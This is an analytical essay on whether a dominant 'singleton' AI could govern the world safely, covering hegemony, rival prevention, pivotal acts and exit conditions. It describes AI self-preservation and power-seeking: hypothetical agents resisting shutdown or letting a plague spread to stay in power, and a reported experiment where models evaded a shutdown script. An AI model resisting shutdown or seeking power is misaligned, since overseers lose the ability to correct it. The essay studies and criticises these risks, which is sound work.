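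These two changes are connected, because a country that spends more abroad than it earns there has to borrow the difference and so can't be a net lender. Victorian Britain imported more goods than it exported and still lent heavily, because it earned enough from shipping, finance and earlier investments to do both. A country without such earnings may have to choose between being the market of last resort and being the world's banker.

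Crisis lending, by contrast, expanded. In a central-bank swap, the US Federal Reserve gives another central bank dollars in return for that bank's currency, and the two agree to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own commercial banks and bears the risk that they won't repay. The Federal Reserve had nearly $600 billion in swaps outstanding at the end of 2008 and about $450 billion during the 2020 pandemic. Most countries never had access to these swaps, so they were hardly a public good in the strict sense, although a collapse of the European banks would have hurt everyone.

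The Federal Reserve made its swap lines with the central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area permanent in 2013. They were still in place in 2025, when President Trump raised the average American tariff to its highest level since the 1930s. The United States had retreated from the first task on Kindleberger's original list, keeping its market open to other countries' goods, while it remained ready to perform the third, lending in a crisis.

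One country can perform some of these tasks and not others for years, though neglecting one may eventually damage another. In the 1920s the United States lent to Europe while keeping its tariffs high. Its debtors couldn't sell enough to earn the dollars they owed, so they paid old loans with new ones, and when the lending dried up, many couldn't pay. Trade barriers could also reduce the importance of American crisis lending, since countries that sell less to America are likely to use the dollar less and would then need fewer emergency dollars.

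### Where a singleton would differ

A hegemon's rivals affect what it does. Webb and Krasner point out that after 1945, economic cooperation involved only countries on the American side of the Cold War. The United States had a reason to keep its allies prosperous, because poor ones might have turned to the Soviet Union. A singleton would lack this reason because it would have no rival.

Rivals also give other countries an alternative. When Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy, the United States eventually took over. If a singleton neglected a task, others might be able to step in, but only if it let them. On the other hand, a singleton wouldn't lose its position to a competitor. Gilpin expects every hegemon to decline as other countries catch up and the costs of leadership grow, and Eichengreen thinks a hegemon's stabilising efforts tend to weaken its ability to continue them.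 A singleton might still waste resources in the same way.

A singleton could also compel, whereas a hegemon mostly has to persuade, pay or threaten. Much of what Britain and America did for the world economy was buying and lending, which other countries could refuse. The record is therefore better evidence of which tasks a world economy needs done than of how a singleton would do them.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) offers one reason why an agency with no rivals would supply order, based on Olson's work on predatory rulers. In Thompson's model, a superintelligence cares nothing for people but wants what they produce. Suppose it could either seize 100 units of output this year and only 10 a year after that, because people would stop producing more than they needed, or take a tax of 40 every year. Taxing is better for it if it values next year's income at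 least two thirds as much as this year's. A machine that expects to last for centuries probably values future income at least that much.

This mostly explains restraint, but it also gives the ruler a limited reason to provide public goods. If it takes 40 per cent of all output, it loses 12 when a slump destroys output worth 30. It would pay up to 12 to prevent the slump but not 20, even though paying 20 would leave the world 10 better off. Like Kindleberger's hegemon, it might bear the whole cost of a rescue, but only if that was less than its own loss.

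The argument also depends on the ruler needing human output. Thompson replies that even a machine better than people at everything might leave some work to them so that it could work on harder problems. But this would be worthwhile only while people produced more than the land and energy they used could yield if used another way. A superintelligence could probably find better uses for both, and then only its goals would give it a reason to prevent a depression.

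## Are stopping rivals and self-defence one function, and do the others reduce to it?

A singleton can prevent a depression, or do anything else in its mandate, only while it remains a singleton. This suggests an argument that the four candidate functions are really one:

1. A singleton has to perform each of its functions reliably.
2. A rival of comparable power could stop it from performing any of them.
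3. It can therefore be reliable only if it has no such rival, which means keeping its decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate the world.
4. So every function includes keeping the advantage.
5. The functions have no end date, so the singleton's real mandate is to keep its advantage for good.

If this is right, rival prevention and self-defence are the same function, which is keeping the singleton's advantage, while threat blocking and coordination are uses of that advantage. Countries that agreed to a singleton for protection against plagues would then be creating a permanent ruler without realising it.

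### Why a modest goal could lead to supremacy

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. For similar reasons, it would store copies of its data in several places and look out for deception. It would also resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

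Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom (2012) calls this the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. His examples include survival, resources, better technology and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

A singleton would still have these reasons after defeating all its rivals. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use materials from other star systems to build stronger defences around that planet. Self-replicating probes would let it gather the materials with very little effort, so even small improvements might be worth having. A night watchman that reasoned like this might stop every country from claiming space, then take it all as a buffer zone.

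Actual proposals fit the first three steps of the argument. Goertzel's AI Nanny has to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out "its other goals". In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman gives the prevention of comparably powerful ASIs as an example of stopping actions that would take away the night watchman's ability to protect the world. Both treat rival prevention as a means to something else. Step 4 is the stronger claim that rival prevention is part of every function.

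### Five test cases

The table applies the success conditions for each function to five situations.

| Case | Rival prevention | Self-defence | Other functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plague gets past a secure singleton | Succeeds | Succeeds | Threat blocking fails |
| An insider secretly changes its goals | Succeeds | Fails | Probably fail |
| An equally powerful AI exists, but audits show that it is harmless | Fails | Succeeds | Can succeed |
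| It hands power to a better successor on schedule | Succeeds until the handover | Succeeds | Can succeed |
| It retires by an agreed procedure | Succeeds until it retires | Succeeds | Can succeed, if the dangers have passed or others can deal with them |

The plague shows that a singleton can keep its supremacy and still fail at threat blocking. At least some threats can also be blocked without supremacy. Both Cold War superpowers supported the campaign against smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980, and neither had to dominate the other first.

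The insider case shows that preventing rivals and self-defence are different functions. After the insider's change, no other agency can contest the singleton's position, but the singleton is working for the wrong ends. It would also go on defending its supremacy, so it would still be fulfilling a mandate to keep its advantage. Conversely, an agency can acquire a rival without being attacked. When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, but nobody destroyed or rewrote the US government.

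Self-defence can conflict with stopping rivals. Omohundro expects machines to protect themselves by making copies and spreading them out, which would help them survive a bomb. He thinks a machine would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. But for a singleton, each copy is also a powerful agent that might pursue different goals and become a rival.

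The harmless AI is a problem for step 2, which relies on what an equally powerful system could do. Such a system could stop the singleton from working, but it won't if it doesn't want to. Neyman allows for this, since the night watchman may audit other ASIs instead of preventing them. But an audit's result may no longer hold once the system changes, and a clever system might deceive the auditor. The singleton would have to keep checking and be able to act on a bad result. That takes a good deal of power, but it could take much less than defeating an equally powerful system if the audits catch problems early enough.

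The planned handover is the clearest counterexample to step 5. Goertzel's Nanny has to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so it would fail if it kept its advantage permanently. The successor would presumably exist for a while before taking over, and the Nanny would have a smarter rival during that time. This needn't breach the ban on technologies that threaten the Nanny's other goals, because handing over is one of those goals.

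A defender of the collapse argument could reply that the world still has a singleton and the advantage has only changed hands. But this reply changes the conclusion, because if what matters is that some trustworthy agency is supreme, the Nanny has no reason to defend itself against a better one.

Retirement is a similar case, since an authorised shutdown isn't a failure of self-defence.

### What survives of the argument

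The four functions are distinct, since a singleton can succeed at some while failing at others. The claim that a singleton must prevent rivals to perform the other functions is partly true. It has to be strong enough that no hostile agency can stop it from working. This may take a decisive strategic advantage if hostile agencies could grow quickly and in secret, but otherwise it may take much less.

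Neyman considers some arrangements without such an advantage. Countries might refuse to give the night watchman enough weapons to stop a great power, leaving it to rely on diplomacy. Or an American night watchman and a Chinese one might oversee each other. Strictly speaking, neither arrangement would be a singleton. So a night watchman needs the advantage to be a singleton, but it may not need it to do a singleton's jobs.

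Stopping rivals and defending against outside attack are the hardest functions to separate in practice. Any separate body strong enough to stop every rival to the singleton would be a rival too, so the singleton can't hand over all of that job and remain supreme. Protection against corruption is easier to separate, because outside auditors could check the singleton's goals without being able to overpower it.

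### Survival under uncertainty

A better version of the collapse argument is that a singleton, whatever its mandate, will put its own survival first when that conflicts with one of its functions. It can't be sure which newcomers are harmless, and losing power would end all its future work, while failing at one job once usually wouldn't.

Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a singleton expects to prevent one catastrophe per century for 10,000 years, each of which would otherwise kill a billion people. Its survival would then save 100 billion lives. Now suppose a plague threatens to kill a billion people. To stop it, the singleton would have to share advanced biotechnology with thousands of laboratories, which would raise the chance of its overthrow by 2 percentage points. Sharing would save a billion lives now but lose an expected 2 billion later, so a singleton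 that simply added up lives would let the plague spread, neglecting threat blocking today in order to do more of it later.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a formal basis for the idea that survival is useful for nearly any goal. In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same prospect as if it had died, and it has other options too.

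Power is often hard to compare, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. An agent that likes most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few terrible ones, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants a better chance of the few good ones. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. But this matters less for agents close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no prospect is better than that for an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney expects most such agents to find near-absolute power tempting, unless their prospects are already very good without it or seeking it would mean giving up a great deal. This makes a singleton less likely to give up its position, because it already has something close to absolute power and has made most of the sacrifices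 needed to get it.

There are two reasons to doubt that the result applies to a well-designed singleton. First, staying in power without intervening isn't always equivalent to being absent. If the singleton's goals include people governing themselves, staying might be a poor substitute for leaving, since everyone would know that it could still overrule them. Second, Tarsney assumes complete ignorance of the agent's goals, whereas the builders of a minimal singleton would be trying to choose them.

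Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Showing that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree would also require showing that their other goals would be too weak to stop them.

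This is a good reply to the plague example, in which the singleton only added up lives. A doctor who dies of an infection can't treat anyone else, yet many doctors accept some risk to treat the patient in front of them. A singleton could have a similar duty to people in immediate danger. It would be hard to make this duty strong enough to hold when the singleton calculates that 100 billion lives are at stake, but not so strong that an enemy could destroy the singleton by putting a few people in danger.

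*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment that tested whether existing AI models resist being turned off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions also explained how to comply.

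The stakes in this experiment were very low, so it is weak evidence about how a singleton would act if it believed billions of lives depended on it. It does suggest that instructions should state clearly whether finishing the task or obeying an order to stop takes priority.

### Building in a way out

A time limit reduces what a singleton has to lose. If the singleton in the plague example had a 200-year term and cared only about that term, its survival would be worth two prevented catastrophes, or 2 billion lives. A 2-point risk of overthrow would then mean an expected loss of 40 million lives, so the singleton would fight the plague.

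But if the singleton still cares about the catastrophes of later centuries, its survival matters as much as before, and the deadline is only an obstacle. If it doesn't care about them, it has no reason in year 199 to stop something that will kill everyone in year 201. It would be better for the singleton to care about the later world and expect others to look after it. If its successor would prevent 90 per cent of the later catastrophes, a 2-point risk of losing power would mean 200 million expected deaths, and the singleton would still fight the plague. A singleton is therefore less desperate to survive if it believes its successors will be good.

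A singleton's consent to amendment depends on what Thorstad calls conditional preferences. Thorstad's example is a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. A singleton could likewise prefer to stay in power but also prefer to stop if the right people asked it to. It might comply because the request is evidence that something is going badly wrong, though this reason is weaker for a superintelligence that thinks it understands the situation better than the people asking. It might also comply out of respect for their wishes, a reason that doesn't depend on who knows more.

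The singleton would also have to stay out of the decision to shut it down. Thorstad treats obeying a shutdown request and not trying to prevent one as separate requirements. A singleton that obeyed every order could still stay in power indefinitely by preventing anyone from ordering it to shut down. The second requirement is especially important for Neyman's night watchman, which the world's major powers can amend or retire only by consensus. If it preferred to stay in power, it would need to persuade only one of them to object.

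Another option is to make the singleton indifferent to how long it lasts. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid without preferring shorter or longer games. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An indifferent agent picks the short game half the time, however many coins it could collect in the long one. This would be a poor design for a singleton because, although it wouldn't cling to power, it would have little reason to resist a coup that cut its rule short.

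The most direct solution is a duty to yield, as in Goertzel's clause. A rule that merely blocks a machine from pursuing its goals may not last. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines giving a machine a revulsion against altering its own code, and expects it to find a way round this, perhaps by building other machines to do the computing it can't. The duty would therefore have to be one of the singleton's final goals. Agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, which would help the designers here, because a singleton that wanted to hand over power would resist attempts to remove that goal. Goertzel makes a similar point in reply to critics who expect the Nanny to turn into a dictator, arguing that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and isn't a law about all intelligent systems.

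Goertzel's wording requires only that the successor be more intelligent, so the Nanny might comply by building a slightly cleverer copy of itself. Its inhibition against doing things a strong majority would oppose might prevent this, but only if such a majority did oppose it.

The best time to install such a duty is before the singleton has any power. Bostrom notes that an agent may have reason to change its final goals if others won't otherwise trust it. It could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. An AI that needed the consent of several great powers might accept a duty to retire in this way. Once supreme, it would no longer need their trust and would have much less reason to agree.

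### Must the advantage be permanent?

Step 5 of the collapse argument assumes that the functions last for ever. Even if a singleton needs supremacy to perform its functions, it needs supremacy only while those functions are necessary. Threat blocking might become unnecessary if people developed good enough defences or spread out so widely that no single disaster could reach them all. Rival prevention is harder to finish because the knowledge of how to build a powerful AI won't go away. But if the only reason to prevent rivals was to keep the peace, and the peace no longer depended on the singleton, rival prevention could end too.

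Permanence is also much harder to achieve than lasting a long time. Suppose a singleton has a 1 per cent chance in each century of being overthrown or corrupted. It has a 95 per cent chance of lasting five centuries, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred centuries. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk until it was close to zero. Most of the measures that would reduce the risk, such as tighter surveillance and fewer independent centres of power, are also reasons people fear a singleton.

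Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects to Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which includes the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence. The end of the universe would destroy every agency, whatever it did, and so might vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light. Taken literally, Bostrom's definition might therefore describe nothing. He presumably had threats from other agents in mind, and the definition works well enough if limited to those.

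A mandate can have an expiry date. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence becomes a de facto world government. It recommends an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, because people will design a better government once they have had more time to think and better AI to help them. Its precedent is Intelsat, a satellite communications body. Several countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements, and permanent ones replaced these in 1973. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, and the permanent agreement limited any member to 40 per cent.

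Intelsat is an encouraging example of a dominant member accepting a smaller share. But the United States had to deal with the other members on many other matters, and those members could have built their own satellites. A project with a decisive strategic advantage would not face these pressures. Forethought concedes that such a project would give power back to others only by choice.

### Would a singleton hold together?

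Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that a singleton's advantage couldn't last long, because minds and governments stay unified only while they struggle against something outside themselves. With no outside enemy, a singleton's departments would compete for resources, as armies and intelligence agencies do within a state, and even parts that agreed on ultimate values would have conflicting practical interests. Its values would also go out of date as it changed the world. Palladium's example is liberty, which seemed a clear idea in eighteenth-century America and has since become ambiguous, partly through its own success.

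The article adds a mathematical argument. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and others limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and researchers who wanted to design an AI that could prove its own values stable have largely given up. This shows that stability is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove, but a singleton could still be stable without a proof, just as many people never betray their friends even though they can't prove that they won't.

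The argument about factions is stronger, but it relies mostly on human examples. Soldiers and spies compete partly because they have separate careers and families. Copies of one AI might have no separate interests, and their values might hardly drift, if *AGI and Lock-in* is right. However, if a singleton trained different parts of itself on different tasks, each part might come to care more about its own task than about the whole.

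A related worry is gradual decay. Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* points out that large software systems and legal systems become harder to change as their parts become more entangled. It also notes that older firms grow more slowly and that empires fall. It cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that the risk of a state's collapse rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries.

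Those premodern states had neighbours who could invade when they weakened. A singleton would have none, so it might keep its supremacy for centuries while becoming slower and worse at everything else. That would be another case of keeping the advantage but failing at the mandate.

A 2005 post on Econlib gives a reason to think a bad regime would last longer without rivals. It argues that totalitarian states survive if they solve the problem of succession. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and some of those leaders lose faith in the system. A world government wouldn't have this problem, and a machine that never died might not need a successor.

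These predictions are compatible, since a regime can keep power while its purposes drift. They also make a permanent mandate look especially unwise, because if a singleton's values drift or it decays, the people living under it will need some way to replace it.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton that doubted its own stability might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they had good uses. It might also avoid technologies that would make its collapse more dangerous, such as cheap ways to produce weapons of mass destruction. A singleton that wanted only to keep its advantage would have reason to avoid the first kind, but it would have reason to avoid the second only if cheap weapons also threatened its rule. One that wanted to protect people would have reason to avoid the second kind even if it was certain to fall.

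## Could one decisive act replace a standing function?

A permanent singleton might decay or go wrong, which is a reason to ask whether one powerful intervention could do its job instead. A town with malaria can spray its mosquitoes every summer, or it can drain the swamp where they breed. Spraying is a standing function because someone has to keep doing it, while draining is a single act, after which the town only has to keep its ditches clear. Some writers hope that an advanced AI could make a similar one-time change for the whole world.

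### Genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares several types of AI system, including genies and sovereigns. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-term. Unlike in Hobbes, the word "sovereign" doesn't imply supreme authority, so an AI that worked in an office without asking for instructions would be one. One reader suggested self-driving cars as present-day sovereigns and industrial robots as genies.

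The Nanny, the Gatekeeper and the night watchman are all sovereigns in this sense, because each has a continuing mandate and acts on it without waiting for orders. A genie seems better suited to a single act. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on the AI safety website Arbital, says a genie's task should be one it can finish with a bounded amount of effort, where more effort does not keep improving the result. For example, a machine with a suitable goal paints one car pink and stops, while a badly designed one goes on to paint everything else.

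A genie leaves more power with its users than a sovereign does. Arbital points out that a sovereign's builders face temptation mainly while they are building it, whereas whoever commands a genie faces it for as long as they have the genie. Bostrom similarly sees an advantage in sovereigns because no operator can hijack one once it is running. He also thinks the distinction between the two types is slight, since each could more or less imitate the other.

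An exchange under the Arbital entry shows how easily a genie could become a sovereign. One participant objected that a genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The participant suggested that the machine could instead consult a person occasionally and otherwise act on its predictions of that person's orders. If the predictions were good, it would behave as the genie would have, but it could run for years with hardly any orders. Another participant replied that predicting what people want is much harder than carrying out a modest order carefully. For example, a cautious machine could make a burrito without working out how AI-made burritos would affect society.

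The choice between a genie and a sovereign doesn't determine whether a function is standing. People could order a genie to inspect the world's laboratories every Monday forever, or build a sovereign whose only goal was to deflect one asteroid and then switch itself off.

### Pivotal acts

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined the best-known version of the single decisive act, the pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately strict, because people can claim some remote connection between almost any project and saving the world. For example, a researcher could argue that unemployed truck drivers slow the economy, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build dangerous AI.

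Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. Most inventions are ordinary cards that don't change the game. An act that changed the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would not. Arbital includes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis among its examples of events that aren't pivotal.

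A pivotal act therefore needn't remove the danger. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that makes digital copies of fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years' work in a day, so they might solve the problem of making AI safe before anyone else built a dangerous one. Another example is preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, which Arbital hopes would be necessary "only temporarily". Arbital rates a world government that monitored dangerous technologies as only borderline, presumably because monitoring doesn't change which dangerous technologies are possible.

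*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates the Arbital definition to 2015 and suggests that most people later picked up the term from context without reading the definition. Many of them now take it to mean stopping every other AI project by force. Yudkowsky's own writing encouraged this. In a 2022 essay, he argued that there are no "weak" pivotal acts, meaning acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform and that would stop other AIs from destroying the world a year later. His example of a strong enough act was to burn all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. He later said he chose the example to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

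### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that even planning such an act does harm. He imagines a laboratory that means to use its AI to shut down all the others by sabotage or threats. It would have to hire people who could tolerate being at odds with the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop trusting it. Recruits who questioned the plan would arouse suspicion inside the laboratory. Rival developers would hear about the plan from departing staff, fear for their own safety and race harder. If the laboratory got a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could intervene.

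Critch also finds a gap in the reasoning behind the plan. Even if one of the other AI projects would eventually cause human extinction unless someone restrained them, it doesn't follow that the first developer of safe AI must be the one to do so. Before building safe AI, that developer would probably develop other startling capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Governments might then regulate the field.

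A LessWrong commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* replied that planning to act alone could cause all the harms Critch lists and still be the better bet, if getting many institutions to act together is far harder. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the list settles the matter. But Critch's point about intentions still holds, because the harm begins years before the act and happens even if the laboratory never gets the chance to act.

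Critch still wants humanity to have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests that many states and companies could together build an "AI immune system", with much better computer security and a network of devices that disable hardware running rogue AI. Each would contribute a part, so none would have to change the whole world at once. Yudkowsky asked who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Other commenters asked about false alarms, and whether a detector complex enough to recognise rogue AI could be safe from hacking.

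Those questions also apply to the single laboratory's plan. A commenter on Critch's first essay argued that destroying hardware achieves little unless someone also prevents people from rebuilding it. Another objection there was that any act decisive enough to count would make whoever carried it out a world government. Critch's immune system has more owners, but it also requires continuous monitoring. The disagreement is therefore largely about who should hold a standing function and how they should get it.

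### When one act is enough

A single act can replace a standing function if it leaves the world in a state where the danger can't return, or where ordinary means can deal with it if it does. Draining the swamp works because ditches are cheap to maintain. Burning all GPUs isn't enough by itself, because people would still know how to make them. Someone would have to keep burning the new ones or guard the factories, which is a standing function.

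The campaign against smallpox shows how rarely the first condition holds completely. Once the disease was gone, countries could stop vaccinating everyone, but one American and one Russian laboratory kept samples of the virus under guard. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had assembled horsepox, a close relative of the virus, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Eradication has been a great success, but its permanence now depends on vaccine stockpiles and on monitoring DNA orders.

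A danger usually returns because people still have, or rediscover, the knowledge behind it. In his "easy nukes" story, Bostrom imagines civilisation collapsing until nobody can assemble a bomb any more. The danger would remain even then, because survivors would pass the secret down, or their descendants would rediscover it once they resumed nuclear physics. No single act can deal with a vulnerability that no defence can close, because that vulnerability is permanent.

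The second condition depends on how good ordinary defences are. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attacking can be easier than defending and partly because people wouldn't trust the good systems with enough power. Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity and international coordination probably wouldn't be enough. The remaining options would be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AIs that people couldn't correct, and both of these are standing functions.

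### Fifty years of risk

A decisive act protects the world much less if the danger later returns. Suppose, for illustration, that the world runs a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe every year. Its chance of getting through 50 years is then about 36 per cent (0.98^50). If one act eliminates the risk for ten years, after which it returns to 2 per cent, the chance rises to about 45 per cent. Standing enforcement that holds the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent raises it to about 95 per cent.

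But an enforcer can go wrong too, for example by becoming a permanent tyranny. Suppose this would be as bad as the catastrophe the enforcer prevents. The last column of the table shows how high the yearly chance of the enforcer going wrong must be for enforcement to lose its advantage over each alternative.

| What happens without standing enforcement | Chance of surviving 50 years | Enforcement is no better if the enforcer's own yearly risk reaches |
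|---|---|---|
| The risk stays at 2 per cent | 36% | 1.9% |
| One act removes the risk for ten years, then it returns | 45% | 1.5% |
| Many small improvements cut the risk by a tenth every year | 82% | 0.3% |
| One act removes the risk for ten years, and people use the time to cut the later risk to 0.2 per cent | 92% | 0.06% |

An enforcer with a 1 per cent yearly chance of going wrong would bring survival down from 95 to 58 per cent. That is still better than doing nothing or an act that merely delays the danger, but much worse than the other two alternatives. If people could catch and correct half of the enforcer's failures before they became permanent, each threshold in the last column would double, so a way to correct the enforcer is very valuable.

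The fourth row is close to Arbital's idea, since the acts Arbital describes are meant to gain time for something better. Bostrom describes a more modest version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. A new destructive technology may need specialised equipment at first, so closer screening of the few people who can use it could give several years to prepare lasting measures.

The third row supports a criticism of the whole concept. In a comment on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one reader complained that the term encourages people to look for heroic actions, which are mostly not how complex systems become safer. Flying, for instance, became safer through thousands of small changes. But the 82 per cent depends on the risk falling every year. Pilots and engineers could study each crash and try again, whereas nobody could learn from an AI that killed everyone.

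The numbers also bear on Critch's worries. The ten-year act multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.2, so it would do more harm than good if it had more than an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Even without an accident, if ten years of racing and mistrust before the act doubled the yearly risk to 4 per cent, this would cancel out the benefit of the ten safe years that followed.

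### Which functions could ever be finished?

A single act can complete some parts of threat blocking, such as deflecting a particular asteroid or destroying the last stock of a virus that nobody can recreate. But stopping lone attackers remains necessary while the means of attack are easy to get, and checking new technologies for hidden dangers remains necessary while people keep inventing things. The function as a whole could end only if good defences made the remaining dangers manageable.

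One decisive act can settle a coordination problem if nobody gains by breaking the solution. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Drivers have had no reason to go back since, because driving on the left would mean meeting everyone else head-on. By contrast, ending an arms race requires continued inspection, because each country gains by secretly rearming. A singleton could solve the first kind of problem with one act, but it would still need a standing coordination function because new coordination failures would keep appearing.

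Destroying every competing project wouldn't complete the function of preventing rivals, because people would still know how to start another. If rivals stopped being dangerous, the function would become unnecessary rather than complete.

No single act can complete a singleton's self-defence, because surviving one day doesn't guarantee surviving the next. The singleton has to keep defending itself until it retires.

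A single act could complete some tasks within threat blocking and coordination, but it could not replace any of the four functions entirely. It could still reduce the ongoing work a function requires. For example, destroying every stock of a weapon might leave inspectors with a few factories to watch instead of thousands of bunkers.

### End dates and exit conditions

A standing function doesn't have to be permanent. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. The Nanny must hand over power on a set date, but humanity might not mature as predictably as children do.

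An exit condition would tie the enforcer's retirement to the state of the world instead of a fixed date. Suppose an enforcer lets through a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of going wrong. It is worth keeping as long as the risk without it would be above 0.6 per cent a year. If that outside risk starts at 2 per cent and falls by 0.05 percentage points a year, the enforcer should retire after 28 years. A fixed limit of 20 years would end it eight years too early, but the extra risk over those years would total only about 2 per cent.

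If the outside risk were still 2 per cent a year when the enforcer left on the fixed date, the world would have a 55 per cent chance of surviving the next 30 years, compared with 83 per cent if the enforcer stayed.

This seems to favour an exit condition, but somebody has to judge when the world has met it. Successful enforcement makes that hard to judge, because a quiet year might mean that the danger has passed or that enforcement is working. Health officials could stop vaccinating against smallpox because they could look for cases and contain any they found. But nobody could safely test whether the world still needed protection from a weapon that would kill everyone the first time it got through. An enforcer that preferred to stay could also exploit the uncertainty by always finding another reason for caution.

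A compromise is to let the mandate expire by default and allow people outside the singleton to renew it for a limited period. British income tax works this way. Parliament brought it back in 1842 as a three-year measure, and it still lapses every April unless Parliament renews it. Parliament has always renewed it, which suggests that renewal can become a habit. But the tax has changed a great deal, because each renewal gives legislators a chance to alter it. For a singleton, those regular chances to correct the mandate may matter more than the end date.

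An enforcer would also have to dismantle its tools before leaving, or it would create the "turnkey totalitarianism" that Bostrom warns about. Whoever took control of its surveillance network and robots could become the next singleton, without any mandate. Destroying them would help, but people would still know how to build them.

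## Which lower-level powers does each function need?

A singleton could use one network of cameras to find people who are making plagues, running secret AI projects or plotting against it. If most functions need the same tools, giving it fewer functions may not make it much less powerful.

Proposals for a minimal singleton mention or imply nine lower-level powers:

- Monitoring: finding out what people, companies and states are doing.
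- Inspection: entering laboratories and examining AI systems, even while their developers are still training them.
- Forcible interception: physically stopping an act before anyone completes it.
- Interpretation: deciding what the mandate covers in a particular case.
- Compelling states: making a government do something it has refused to do.
- Acquiring resources, such as money, energy and machines.
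- Maintenance: keeping itself in working order.
- Self-improvement: making itself more capable.
- Succession: choosing or approving whatever replaces it.

Hobbes's procedure of taking away one power at a time works here too. In the table, a power is "required" if the singleton would fail at a large part of the job if nobody exercised it, though someone other than the singleton may do so. A power is "helpful" if the job goes better with it but doesn't depend on it. Agreement enforcement has its own column because it is distinct from coordination.

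| Power | Threat blocking | Rival prevention | Self-defence | Coordination | Agreement enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Required: nobody can stop a plot they haven't noticed | Required: a state could build a rival in secret | Required, but mostly of its own systems: it can't undo tampering it hasn't noticed | Required, mostly of states and companies: hidden cheating ruins many solutions | Helpful |
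| Inspection | Required: some dangers show up only inside laboratories | Required: a rival AI starts out as a training run | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Forcible interception | Required: some attackers don't fear punishment | Required: a finished rival may be too strong to stop | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Interpretation | Required: someone must judge which dangers are grave enough | Required: someone must judge what counts as a rival | Required: someone must judge which changes to it are authorised | Required: someone must judge which failures matter | Required: someone must judge what an agreement means |
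| Compelling states | Required: one careless state can endanger everyone | Required: states can build rivals or shelter people who do | Helpful | Required: holdouts can wreck a bargain | Required, but only against signatories: cheats rarely pay fines willingly |
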